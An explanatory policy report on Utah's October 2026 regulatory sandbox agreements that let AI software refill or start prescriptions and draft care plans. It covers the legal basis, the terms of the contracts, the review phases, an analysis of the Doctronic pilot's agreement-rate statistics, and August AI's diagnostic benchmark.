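# Utah's October 2026 agreements on AI in health care: August AI, Expect Fitness, two hospital systems and outside evaluators

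## What Utah signed in October 2026 and the law that allows it

On 5 October 2026 the US state of Utah announced agreements with three companies and two hospital systems on the use of AI in patient care. The three company agreements let software authorise medicine refills, prescribe an acne cream and draw up exercises for pelvic floor problems, all tasks that state law otherwise reserves for licensed clinicians. All five agreements belong to what Utah calls its AI sandbox, a programme in which an organisation tests an AI product under a temporary exception to a specific state rule. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the Office), part of the state's Department of Commerce, negotiates the exceptions and supervises the tests.

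The agreements were part of a larger package. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Commerce News & Announcements* describes a new healthcare "pillar" for the state's Pro-Human AI Initiative, which dates from December 2025, along with the new pilots and partnerships with outside evaluators, which are organisations that test a product or check a company's data independently of the company. Tracy Gruber, who heads Utah's Department of Health and Human Services, also joined the initiative's taskforce. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) describes the aim as testing whether the technology can widen access to care without replacing human medical judgement. Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) focuses more on the hospital systems, which had signed contracts to test tools and report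 back.

Utah announced the agreements in October 2026 but did not sign all of them that month. The Division of Professional Licensing, the Utah agency that licenses clinicians, co-signed all five agreements. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Authorized AI Pilots*, the public record of the agreements, gives the following dates.

| Organisation | Task | Date of signing | Term | Status on 17 October 2026 |
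|---|---|---|---|---|
| August AI (August Labs, Inc.) | Authorises routine refills of medicines a patient already takes | 2 October 2026 | Up to 12 months from the start | Not started |
| Expect Fitness | Drafts pelvic floor exercise and care plans for adult women | 2 October 2026 | Up to 12 months from the start | Not started |
| Nolla Health (Magic Health, Inc. and Magic Health Services, LLC) | Prescribes creams and gels for acne | 22 September 2026 | 5 October 2026 to 5 October 2027 | Active |
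| University of Utah Health | Sets terms for future pilots | 10 September 2026 | Open-ended; 12 months for each pilot | No pilot approved |
| Intermountain Health | Sets terms for future pilots | September 2026 | Open-ended; 12 months for each pilot | No pilot approved |

So only two of the five date from October, and neither of those two products was yet operating under its exception. The hospital agreements are master agreements: they fix the terms on which the Office can later approve individual pilots, and by themselves they authorise nothing. That leaves one new pilot actually running, Nolla's. (Some coverage dates its launch to September, among it ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), which fits the signature but not the start of the term.)

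### Why a licensing rule stands in the way

US states exercise much of their control over health care through rules about people. Zach Boyd, the Office's director, made this point to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) and said the rules at issue were Utah's scope-of-practice and professional practice laws. Scope-of-practice laws define which acts each licensed profession may perform, such as prescribing or planning a course of physical therapy.

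Software holds no licence, so if it makes a decision in place of a licensed human, somebody is exposed to legal action. In *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, the law firm Dinsmore wrote about Doctronic, a company with an earlier refill pilot, and said that a system that makes clinical judgements and prescribes is arguably practising medicine. The Division of Professional Licensing could pursue the company for unlicensed conduct, and could pursue a doctor who relied on the software for unprofessional conduct. An app that prescribes after an online questionnaire may well also breach Utah's telehealth requirements, the rules for treating patients at a distance.

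Federal law is a separate obstacle. Neither state nor federal law technically allows AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), though it reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a sandbox can waive only the state restrictions.

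### What a regulatory mitigation agreement changes

Utah uses a contract called a regulatory mitigation agreement. Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), chapter 13-72 of the Utah Code, authorizes these contracts and also created the Office. It defines such a contract as one that lets a participant use AI "despite a law or rule that might impede or interfere" with that use. An agreement may give the participant time to fix a breach before any penalty (a "cure period"), reduce civil fines, or set other terms tailored to the product, such as safeguards and reporting.

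These forms differ a lot in strength, as two expired agreements in the Office's public record show. ElizaChat, an app that held supportive conversations with school students, got only a cure period. If a conversation became mental health therapy, the company had 30 days to report the problem, tell the users and fix it before the Division would act. Under the agreement with Dentacor, which brings dental hygiene care to shelters and recovery programmes, matching conclusions from a hygienist and an AI tool for reading X-rays could replace a dentist's oversight, but only for three conditions.

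The three new pilots get something closer to immunity from the licensing agency. The Division has promised not to bring an enforcement action for unlicensed or unprofessional conduct, or under the telehealth requirements, as long as the AI works under the agreed protocol. For Nolla, the promise also covers the physicians who rely on the system. While Expect Fitness follows its protocols, the state also treats its platform as meeting Utah's AI disclosure law and the rule that a physical therapist must manage each patient's care.

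Schedule A of each agreement lists the sections of law that the promise covers. The promise does not apply to anything else the company offers. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) also has a second schedule containing the company's proposal and safety protocol, which turns what the company said in its application into terms of the contract.

The agreements do not license the software, and the rule is unchanged for everyone else. Only the Legislature, or the agency through its ordinary rule-making, can change the rule, as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The Office says it makes these agreements mainly to gather evidence from pilots on whether a rule needs updating and what the new version should contain. The relief covers only the state's own administrative enforcement, so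 a patient who is harmed can still sue.

### Getting an agreement, and losing it

An applicant has to show the Office five things under the chapter:

- It has the technical expertise to deploy the product responsibly, or to supervise its use.
- It has enough money to meet its obligations during the test.
- The product offers potential consumer benefits that may outweigh the risks of relaxing the rule.
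- It has an effective plan to monitor and reduce those risks.
- The scale, scope and length of the test are suitably limited.

The third test in the statute is weaker than the Office's plain-language version. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox* says a company must satisfy the Office that the likely benefits "outweigh" the risks. The statute requires only *potential* benefits that *may* outweigh them. The Office can hold applicants to the stricter standard, and perhaps it does, but the law also lets it accept less.

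The Office can grant relief only if the head of the agency that regulates the field also signs. For clinical products, that agency is usually the Division of Professional Licensing. Before the agency head signs, outside clinicians and a working group of the state's Medical Licensing Board comment on the proposal.

Every agreement must then specify the limits on the product's use, the safeguards, the relief granted, what the company must disclose to consumers, and the reporting that lets the Office audit it. The Office's public explanation also goes slightly further than the statute here, listing the number of users, who they are and where they are as required terms. The statute requires an agreement to limit the scope of use, but says the limits "may include" those items. Readers therefore have to check a pilot's contract to see whether it caps the number of patients.

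The initial test period, which the chapter calls the demonstration period, can last up to 12 months. The Office can grant at most two 12-month extensions, so a test can last no more than three years. The participant must request an extension at least 30 days before the period ends. Nolla's term ends on 5 October 2027, so its first request would be due by 5 September. After the last extension ends, the ordinary rules apply again in full.

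The Office may terminate an agreement at any time and for any reason, and the participant has no property right or licence to stay in the programme. A participant that breaks the law or the agreement faces immediate removal and the usual civil and criminal penalties. While an agreement is in effect, the Office must regularly audit the participant's use of its AI, and the participant files monthly reports. The Office reports to the Legislature's Business and Labor Interim Committee before 30 November each year. An agreement is not a state endorsement, and the state accepts no responsibility for losses that arise from a participant's conduct.

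### What H.B. 320 added

Parts of this framework date only from 6 May 2026, when H.B. 320, the Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), took effect. The bill created a second kind of contract, the joint interpretation agreement, which clarifies how an existing provision applies to an AI product. This suits a company that is unsure whether a rule forbids its plans and wants an answer before launch. The term that treats Expect Fitness as complying with the disclosure law looks similar to such an agreement, although the Office lists it as relief. The bill also allowed the courts, state-funded schools and universities, and political subdivisions of the state to join agreements.

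The bill made consumer disclosures and reporting for audits mandatory in every agreement. It allowed two extensions instead of the one allowed under the 2024 law, raising the maximum term from two years to three. It also changed one of the programme's stated purposes from encouraging the "development" of AI technologies to encouraging their "responsible deployment".

A smaller edit that matters for the October agreements moved the 12-month limit from the agreement to the demonstration period, the time during which the relief is in effect. A company can therefore sign, spend months preparing, and still have its full year. Doctronic's 12 months ran from the date of its agreement. Nolla's began 13 days after signing, and those of August AI and Expect Fitness had not begun. An open-ended master agreement would also have been hard to reconcile with the old wording. The Office may have been reading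 the law this way already, since Legion Health, a psychiatry company that signed a refill agreement in March 2026, had not started its period by October either.

H.B. 320 also deleted three provisions of the 2024 law. The first required the Office to make rules on participants' data use and cybersecurity, and the second required it to work with participants on benchmarks. The third included when a company must compensate users among the matters that mitigation covers. The practical loss may be small, because the Office can still make whatever rules the programme needs, and it writes data and security terms into its contracts. But those protections now depend more on what each contract contains.

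### Refill pilots and care pathway pilots

The Office sorts its prescribing and treatment pilots into two kinds. In a refill pilot, the AI may only renew a prescription that a licensed clinician has already written. It cannot start a medicine or change a dose, and it works from a fixed list of medicines, called a formulary, with roughly 20 to 200 medicines depending on the pilot. August AI's pilot is a refill pilot, as are the earlier Doctronic and Legion Health pilots.

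In a care pathway pilot, the AI assesses the patient and starts treatment for a narrow set of conditions under a fixed protocol. Nolla and Expect Fitness have pilots of this kind. The Office accepts that starting a treatment carries more clinical responsibility than continuing one, and says it therefore applies closer scrutiny and tighter limits. With a refill, a clinician has already examined the patient and chosen the drug, so the software has to judge whether anything has changed since. In a care pathway, there is no earlier decision to rely on, and a mistaken assessment carries through to the treatment.

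Some care pathways may still be no riskier than some refills. Nolla's list includes only creams and gels, and Expect Fitness prescribes no medicine, whereas a refill pilot may handle drugs that require regular laboratory tests.

### Review before and review after

Both kinds of pilot begin under prior review, in which a clinician checks each AI decision before the pharmacy receives the prescription or the patient sees the exercise plan. A pilot may later move to retrospective review, in which a clinician checks decisions after they have taken effect, at first all of them and eventually a sample. A patient may then already be taking a medicine by the time someone notices that the decision was bad. To move to retrospective review, a company ordinarily has to reach a set agreement rate, the share of AI decisions with which the reviewing clinicians agree, and the Office has to approve the move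 in writing.

Nolla's pilot follows this sequence. Its app assesses photographs of an adult's face and prescribes for mild to moderate acne. The price starts at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). At first, two Utah physicians must approve every prescription before it goes out. Accounts of the later stages differ. The Office describes weekly retrospective reviews followed by a monthly sample of at least 10%, while ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews followed by a weekly sample.

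The trade publication Healthcare Dive reported that the three new pilots could ultimately provide care plans and medications "without human review" (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). That is correct if it means no review before the output takes effect. The agreements require checks afterwards.

Still, the phrase is more accurate than the Office's assurances might suggest to a patient. Once August AI reaches its last phase, clinicians need to spot-check only 5% of refills in each class of medicine, so up to 95% could go through without a clinician seeing them. Expect Fitness has tighter limits. A therapist always fully reviews plans for its higher-risk patients, and only the lowest-risk plans can move to spot checks. The Office also tells the public that where it authorises diagnostic support, a licensed clinician reviews the work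 before it changes anyone's care. For Nolla, that is true in the first stage but not in the second.

It is uncertain how soon any of this will happen. The one precedent, Doctronic, has moved slowly. In mid-October 2026, almost a year into its term, it was still in its first phase, with a licensed practitioner authorising every request.

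## The earlier refill pilots of Doctronic and Legion Health

August AI's refill pilot follows two others, from Doctronic and Legion Health. So far, all of Utah's experience with AI refills for real patients comes from Doctronic's pilot. Doctronic, which offers a free medical chatbot and $39 video visits with doctors, signed its agreement in October 2025 and opened its refill service in January 2026. Legion Health, a San Francisco psychiatry company, had not started its pilot by October 2026.

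Doctronic told the state that refills are mostly routine. Doctors often renew a prescription without talking to the patient, or after a standard set of questions, and the wait is one reason people stop taking medicines they need. Matt Pavelle, the company's co-founder, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that "friction" causes about 30% of missed medication. That figure includes patients who cannot afford the drug, and a faster refill does not help them.

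### One refill, from request to pharmacy

The company's proposal, included in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), describes the procedure. All three parties signed the agreement, although it is titled a draft. A patient with high blood pressure might, for example, have no refills left on a lisinopril prescription.

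1. The patient opens a free account. Before any talk about the prescription, Doctronic must disclose who it is, that the patient is dealing with AI, how it will use the patient's data, and how to complain to the Office.
2. An outside firm verifies the patient's identity to a federal standard for remote checks. This also stops one person from collecting the same medicine through several accounts.
3. The patient photographs the old label or the pill bottle. Image recognition software reads the drug, dose and directions and matches the name to the verified identity. If the match fails, the patient gets a technical support address and the process ends there.
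4. Doctronic queries Surescripts, a network that holds records of what pharmacies have dispensed. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.
5. The chatbot questions the patient under eight headings: the exact medicine and how the patient takes it, the condition it treats, whether it works, side effects, other medicines and supplements, recent changes in health (including whether the patient has had any laboratory tests that were due), allergies, and symptoms.
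6. The software compares the answers with clinical guidelines. It either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days at the same dose or escalates the case to a physician. Conflicting information, a complicated history or a possible drug-related problem should each cause an escalation, and the patient can ask for a human at any point.
7. Under prior review, a Utah physician checks the recommendation before it goes to the pharmacy.
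8. The pharmacist receives a prescription marked as AI-generated and can send it back to a Doctronic physician.

After a limited number of refills, the patient must see a clinician, in person or by telehealth, before getting more.

A physician's name is on the prescription in every phase, but the physician has not always looked at the case. The state's promise not to take enforcement action covers even a physician who serves only as the named prescriber and never deals with the patient. According to the Office's FAQ, a physician approves each refill either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the system. Once prior review ends, the pharmacist may be the only licensed person who handles a refill before the patient takes it.

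The weakest part of the procedure is probably the software's limited information about the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, compares a fill record such as Surescripts with a full health record. A fill record would show that a pharmacy dispensed lisinopril, but not the patient's last kidney test, a run of low blood pressure readings or a hospital note saying that another doctor had stopped the drug. The chatbot can ask about these things, but the answers depend on what the patient knows and remembers.

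The Office argued that clinicians and pharmacists often have no better information in ordinary practice. Emergency departments regularly prescribe without a full record, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill based on the records they have. But the Office conceded that those settings have ways to compensate for missing information that a text chat lacks, such as a physical examination or a pharmacist who remembers the customer. It also conceded that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which is what Doctronic handles.

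The Office considered making access to the health record compulsory, but noted that this would restrict access for people with no regular doctor (22.1% of Utah adults, on one estimate it cited). It instead recommended requiring Doctronic, on a patient's first or second visit, to suggest retrieving the record or booking a free telehealth appointment, and to note the reason if the patient declined. The Office argued that a compulsory rule would add little safety, because the formulary already excludes the drugs for which a full record matters most. It also argued that refills under the softer rule would be about as well informed as those from several ordinary channels, and that the data from the pilot would probably be worth the remaining risk. Part of its argument was that a physician already reviews every refill in phase 1. That will no longer apply when phase 1 ends, but the Office did not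 propose in its memorandum to revisit the question then.

The same memorandum also covered Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The Office wanted Doctronic to delete the malpractice clause and lift the cap for claims over refills. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the Medical Licensing Board, lists clearer terms on liability and better health record requirements among the "enhancements" to the pilot.

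### What Doctronic's software may refill

The formulary in the signed agreement has 192 entries. Most are contraceptives or standard long-term treatments for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma. Some, such as melatonin, ibuprofen and vitamin E, are sold without a prescription. A few carry more risk, notably the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban.

The formulary leaves out controlled substances, injectable drugs and short courses of antibiotics. According to the Office's memorandum, it also leaves out drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes metformin, for which the memorandum itself says a recent kidney test is relevant, and levothyroxine, which doctors adjust by blood test. Among drugs that need laboratory tests, the formulary seems to exclude only those that need especially close monitoring. The difference matters because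 the Office relied on this exclusion when it decided not to require full health records.

The Office has since removed two drugs from the list. One is flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms but can cause dangerous ones in some patients. Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly raised concerns about it, and the Office's May memorandum recommended removing it and any other drug of its class. The other is butalbital, which was listed as part of a headache pill with acetaminophen and caffeine. Butalbital is a barbiturate, a type of sedative that can cause dependence, and Doctronic had promised to concentrate on drugs with low potential for abuse. The FAQ reports its removal without giving a reason. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* now has 190 drugs, which is consistent with the two removals.

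Both drugs had stayed on the formulary after several Utah-licensed doctors and pharmacists reviewed it before launch and recommended cuts, all of which the Office says it adopted. Other clinicians later found problems that the first review had missed. This supports publishing formularies, as Utah does, and suggests that the present list may contain other drugs that don't belong there.

For some riskier drugs that stayed on the list, the Office proposed extra conditions:

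- For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the software would ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, new painkillers and planned procedures before each refill, and any "yes" would go to a physician. The first fill would last 30 days. The patient would need a physician visit at around day 90, a physician's review twice a year after that, and current laboratory results on file.
- For steroids such as prednisone, the software could never renew a short tapering course. Long-term users would see a physician at day 60 and then every quarter.
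- For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, the patient would need a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90.

These conditions make a refill of apixaban look much more like ordinary supervised care than the quick renewal Doctronic advertises. But the first set lists three drugs, and the memorandum does not mention ticagrelor, a fourth prescription drug of the same kind on the formulary.

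### Legion's narrower pilot

Legion's system renews only psychiatric maintenance drugs, such as the antidepressants fluoxetine and sertraline. It is not allowed to renew controlled substances, benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. Patients qualify only if a psychiatrist first prescribed the drug, their condition is stable and they have had no psychiatric hospital stay in the past 12 months, according to Health Tech World's *Startup cleared to use AI for prescribing psychiatric meds* (2026).

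Legion Health's process for patients resembles Doctronic's. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*, patients receive a notice that AI is involved, have their identity and prescription checked, and answer a few targeted questions. Patients who are pregnant or have suicidal thoughts, severe side effects or signs of mania go straight to a clinician.

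Legion's short list of drugs makes the evidence easier to interpret. A review of 250 refills provides some evidence about each drug when there are only a few similar ones, but it might include no refills of many of the 190 drugs on Doctronic's list. However, Legion's software most needs to determine correctly whether a patient has become suicidal, and a patient may not answer that question truthfully in a chat. A doctor who later reads the transcript has no better way to tell whether the answer was true.

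### How each pilot earns less supervision

| Stage | Doctronic | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|
| Prior review | Originally the first 250 patients; now 250 prescriptions in each medication group | First 250 requests |
| Agreement rate needed to move on | No figure in the contract | Over 98% |
| Retrospective review of every case | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests |
| Agreement rate needed to move on | No figure in the contract | Over 99% |
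| Sampling | 5–10% of renewals each month | Random sample each month |

The Legion figures come from a summary of that agreement by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic's contract has benchmarks for the share of requests the AI approves, agreement with physicians and successful transmission to the pharmacy, but gives no numbers for them. The Office has to approve the move to phase 2, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says only that Doctronic must first demonstrate "consistent safety". The Office can therefore refuse for any good reason, but it can also decide what counts as good enough after seeing the results, which a threshold fixed in advance is meant to prevent.

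In phase 2, the contract requires physicians to review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after the fact. The state's letter to the Board matches the contract, but Fierce Healthcare reported that the company would check a 10% sample of cases.

The Office later tightened the rule for leaving phase 1. According to the Office, the old rule let the whole pilot advance once Doctronic had filled 250 prescriptions in total. Blood thinners could therefore have advanced even if nearly all 250 prescriptions were for statins and blood pressure pills. Now each medication group advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group.

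The FAQ does not define the groups. The formulary sorts its drugs into nine classes. If those are the groups, the full list would require 2,250 prescriptions under prior review, nine times as many as before. Commonly prescribed classes will complete prior review first. The class for blood thinners and similar drugs has only five entries, so it could stay under prior review for a long time, which seems right given the risks.

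### What 250 reviewed refills can show

Legion's threshold of more than 98% agreement on 250 refills allows at most 4 disagreements. If there were exactly 4, a rate of 1.6%, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates that fit such a result) would run from about 0.4% to 4%. Doctors would then object to between about 4 and 40 refills in every 1,000.

Luck therefore plays a large part near the threshold. Imagine a system with which doctors would disagree 2% of the time in the long run, so that it just misses the standard. It would still have about a 44% chance of getting through 250 requests with 4 disagreements or fewer. A system with a true rate of 3% would pass about 13% of the time. A better system, with a true rate of 1%, would fail about 11% of the time. (All this treats the requests as independent of each other.)

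The next stage is a stronger test. It requires agreement in more than 99% of 1,000 cases, which allows at most 9 disagreements. Nine disagreements would be consistent with a true disagreement rate between about 0.4% and 1.7%. But the review at this stage is retrospective, so patients may already have the medicine by the time their cases are reviewed.

Small samples are more likely to miss rare harms. Suppose the software makes a seriously harmful mistake once in 2,000 refills. The chance that at least one such mistake occurs in the 250 refills under prior review is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^250, or about 12%. Over the first 1,250 requests, which cover both of Legion's early stages, the chance rises to about 46%. It would take about 6,000 refills to reach 95%.

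If 250 refills pass without any harm, that rules out, at the usual 95% confidence level, only harm rates above about 1.2%, or one in every 83 refills. That rate would be unacceptable for a blood pressure pill. The calculation also includes only harms that someone notices. A doctor who reads the file on the day of the refill will not see that a drug is slowly damaging the patient's kidneys.

Checking 250 cases is still reasonable for a first stage, because it would very likely expose a system that often makes bad mistakes. Doctronic's group-by-group rule also helps catch harms specific to one kind of drug, since a doctor now checks 250 cases in each group. But most harms that occur only once in thousands of cases would have to be caught in later stages. Under Doctronic's contract, the last stage is a monthly check of 5–10% of renewals, so any single bad refill would most likely fall outside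 the sample.

### The published results

The state has released results from Doctronic in three places. The earliest is a status note from about three months after launch, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. By then the Office had received two monthly reports, and neither the company nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which its software and the supervising clinicians disagreed and rated their risk from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk" on a published scale.

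According to the slides for the Medical Licensing Board, reviewing clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The slides also describe the system as generally overcautious and the risk in cases of disagreement as generally mild, but they give no figures for any of these claims.

The third release, a data sheet from May 2026, has the percentages. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare both reported on it:

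- The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%.
- The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed with it in 91% of cases. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results.
- A second physician then reviewed those 9%. In 97% of all recommended renewals, at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate.
- Physicians agreed with 69% of the escalations and called the other 31% overly cautious.

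Neither account gives the number of requests behind these percentages, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. If the 91% came from 100 recommended renewals, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 96%. The Office must have the counts, because the contract requires Doctronic to report each month how many requests its AI accepted and denied and how many of each a physician reviewed.

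At the pilot's percentages, the AI would recommend renewal for 720 of a hypothetical 1,000 requests and escalate the other 280. The first physician would agree with about 655 of the recommended renewals and want more information on about 65. The second physician would agree with the AI on about 43 of those 65, so both physicians would have held back about 22. The physician would consider about 87 of the 280 escalations unnecessary.

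Those 22 cases are the most concerning because the refills would have gone to the pharmacy without prior review. Holding back a refill for a blood test does not necessarily prevent an injury, and Doctronic's own risk ratings suggest that most of these cases were minor. Still, 22 of 720 is 3%, which matters because the company hopes to handle refills in large numbers.

The absence of serious incidents is little evidence that the software is safe, since a doctor approved every refill before any patient received it. In its letter to the Medical Licensing Board, which had asked for the pilot's suspension, the state defended the programme as safe because a physician reviewed every decision. If so, the safety record so far is largely due to the physicians.

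There is even less evidence on benefits. When the pilot launched, the Utah Department of Commerce promised in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) to track whether patients got refills on time and kept taking their medicine, as well as satisfaction, workflow and cost. The Office said in its status note that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measures for later phases. It had only anecdotes, such as reports of round-the-clock access and support in several languages. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts" but gave no number.

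### Why agreement with a doctor is not the same as being right

An agreement rate can include cases in which the AI and the physician are both wrong. Such cases are especially likely here because, according to the results in May, physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about a symptom, or the patient forgot to mention a drug, the physician lacks that information too and may well approve the same bad refill.

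Reviewers may also defer to the software. A doctor who sees a recommendation to renew, and has many more files to get through, may approve renewals they would have rejected if they had judged the case independently. That would raise the agreement rate without making patients safer.

Disagreement between the AI and clinicians is ambiguous too. Doctronic's application cited a company study of 500 urgent-care visits in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, while the treatment plans agreed in 99.2%, so the agreement rate depended heavily on what the researchers compared. Where the diagnoses differed, experts preferred the AI's in 36.1% of cases. Both of Doctronic's chief executives co-wrote the study, and urgent-care diagnosis is a different task from refilling prescriptions, but disagreement is ambiguous in both tasks.

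A single rate also mixes errors that can injure patients, such as renewing a drug they should stop, with unnecessary escalations, which waste some time. Combining Doctronic's figures for renewals and escalations gives an overall agreement rate of about 85%. A program that approved every request would have scored about 74%, assuming physicians would have renewed the prescriptions they thought the AI had escalated needlessly. If doctors would approve 98% or 99% of a set of easier requests, the same program could score close to Legion's threshold or even above it. It therefore matters that Doctronic has to report agreement on acceptances and denials separately.

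The American College of Physicians, a professional society for internists, objected in June 2026 that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe for independent use.

The 91% rate should be compared with how often two doctors agree about the same refill. If doctors also agree 91% of the time, the software matches them as well as they match each other, but if they agree 99% of the time, it is clearly worse. The Office's claim that the two rates are about equal is therefore the most important result of the pilot, but it is the only one without a published figure.

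The second reviews in the May data don't provide a baseline for how often physicians agree with each other. A second physician reviewed only the cases the first had doubts about, not the renewals the first had approved, so the second review could only raise the rate, which went from 91% to 97%. Measuring the baseline would require two physicians to judge the same random set of requests separately, without seeing the AI's recommendation.

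The second reviews suggest, however, that many of the first physicians' doubts had some basis in the cases themselves. If the doubts had been random, a second physician should have agreed with the AI on about 91% of those cases, as physicians did overall, but the actual share was about two-thirds. Another possible explanation is that the second reviewers knew about the first review and partly deferred to it.

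This makes Legion's thresholds look odd. At Doctronic's 91% agreement rate, a run of 250 cases would contain 22 or 23 disagreements, and at 97% it would contain 7 or 8. Legion is allowed only 4. Its pilot covers few drugs and stable patients, so its cases should be easier. But if psychiatrists reviewing the same files agree with each other only 95% of the time, a good system would usually fail the test, and the most likely way to pass would be to have reviewers who rarely object. The Office should find out how often Legion's reviewers agree with each other before it draws any conclusion from a pass.

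The software may also change during the pilot. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, now that physicians have found some escalations overcautious. The Office, however, wrote in the data sheet that overcaution is "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. A retuned system would approve borderline cases that the old one passed to a doctor, so the old agreement rate would no longer apply. The contract's description of the phases does not require the count to restart after such a change.

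### Where the two pilots stand

Doctronic was still in phase 1 in mid-October 2026, although *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) had reported in July that the company expected to switch to fully automated refills soon. Doctronic's formulary page describes it as the only AI in the country with authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop". The contract provides for that authority in later phases, which Doctronic had not reached.

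Legion, which had not started, has no results, and its 98% and 99% thresholds remain untested.

It is unclear whether Doctronic still has an agreement. Its term ended on about 24 October 2026. The contract required Doctronic to request any extension by about 24 September and the Office to grant or refuse it before the term expired. Yet on 24 October the FAQ still described any continuation as "a decision this office has to make". Neither the state nor Doctronic appears to have announced an extension since. The Office may have granted one without announcing it, or the FAQ may have been out of date. If the agreement did lapse, the state's promise of non-enforcement ended too, and Doctronic owed the Office a final report within 30 days, by about 23 November, including any harm to users, complaints and lawsuits.

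The Office's annual report, due before 30 November, should clarify much of this. The Utah Legislature requires it to cover the programme's findings, participation and outcomes, and the 2026 report is the first due since Doctronic's service opened. It does not appear to be public as of early December, although the FAQ describes these reports as public documents. The most useful figures would be the number of requests Doctronic has handled in each medication group and how often its physicians agree with each other.

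## August AI and the refilling of existing prescriptions

August AI, the third company with permission to run a refill pilot, began in India with a free health chatbot on WhatsApp. Anuruddh Mishra founded the company in 2022. According to Entrepreneur India, the chatbot helps people understand symptoms, interpret medical reports and manage ongoing treatment. Microsoft, the company's cloud supplier, says it can also explain medication doses. App users can also upload reports and prescriptions and track their nutrition.

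August reported 1.5 million users in December 2024, about a year after launch, and Microsoft later put the number at 3.5 million in 160 countries. The company is now based in San Francisco. It has raised $12 million in total (Chaturvedi, 2026, *August AI Announces $12 Million in Total Funding From Investors Including Accel*) and is expanding its US service to handle appointments, medical bills and insurance. Refills fit naturally with these services, but authorising one is a clinical decision, unlike booking an appointment.

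According to its App Store disclaimer, August is for general wellness and information and "does not provide medical advice, diagnosis, or treatment". A service that authorises prescriptions cannot sensibly operate under that disclaimer. The state's exception does not cover the rest of the app, and patients may not notice where it ends. Someone could ask the chatbot whether 20 mg is a normal dose, mention feeling dizzy, and then request a refill on the same phone. The answer about the dose would be general information, but the refill would be a decision that Utah normally reserves for a clinician, and the dizziness might be a reason to refuse it.

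The existing app could also make refills safer. If the refill software can use what patients have already uploaded, it may have a recent kidney test that a pharmacy's dispensing record would not show, which would help with the main weakness of Doctronic's procedure. But patients choose what to upload, private conversations in the app's "incognito" mode presumably would not inform a later refill, and new patients would have no history in the app.

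### The company's own accuracy test

August AI's main published evidence is a 2024 paper by Bhatt, Ayyagari and Mishra, *A Scalable Approach to Benchmarking the In-Conversation Differential Diagnostic Accuracy*, which reports a test of diagnosis. All three worked at the company, and Mishra runs it.

The test used 400 clinical vignettes, which are short written cases with a known diagnosis, covering 14 medical specialties. They came from a set that other researchers had already used to test symptom checkers. In each case, a language model played the patient. It was told to use plain language, begin with the most distressing symptom, answer only what August asked, and stick strictly to the case. August questioned this simulated patient and then suggested diagnoses.

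August's answer counted as correct if it gave another name for the same condition or a more specific version of it. A vaguer answer did not count, so "chronic obstructive pulmonary disease" was wrong when the answer was chronic bronchitis. The results were:

- August's first diagnosis was correct in 327 of the 400 cases (81.8%).
- The correct diagnosis was among its first two in 340 cases (85.0%).
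- It referred the patient to the right kind of specialist in 95.8% of cases.
- It asked 16 questions on average, compared with 29 for conventional symptom checkers.

With 400 cases, the first figure has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way. It is a good result compared with older symptom checkers, whose first suggestion is correct between 5% and 50% of the time, according to Bhatt and colleagues.

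August's diagnostic accuracy is weak evidence of how well it would handle refills, mainly because a refill patient already has a diagnosis. The software instead has to detect reasons not to continue the prescription, such as a pregnancy, a new drug that interacts with the old one, or a dose that another doctor has since changed. A program could be very good at naming diseases and still miss these. The 73 cases in which August's first diagnosis was wrong also don't imply that it would get 18% of refills wrong.

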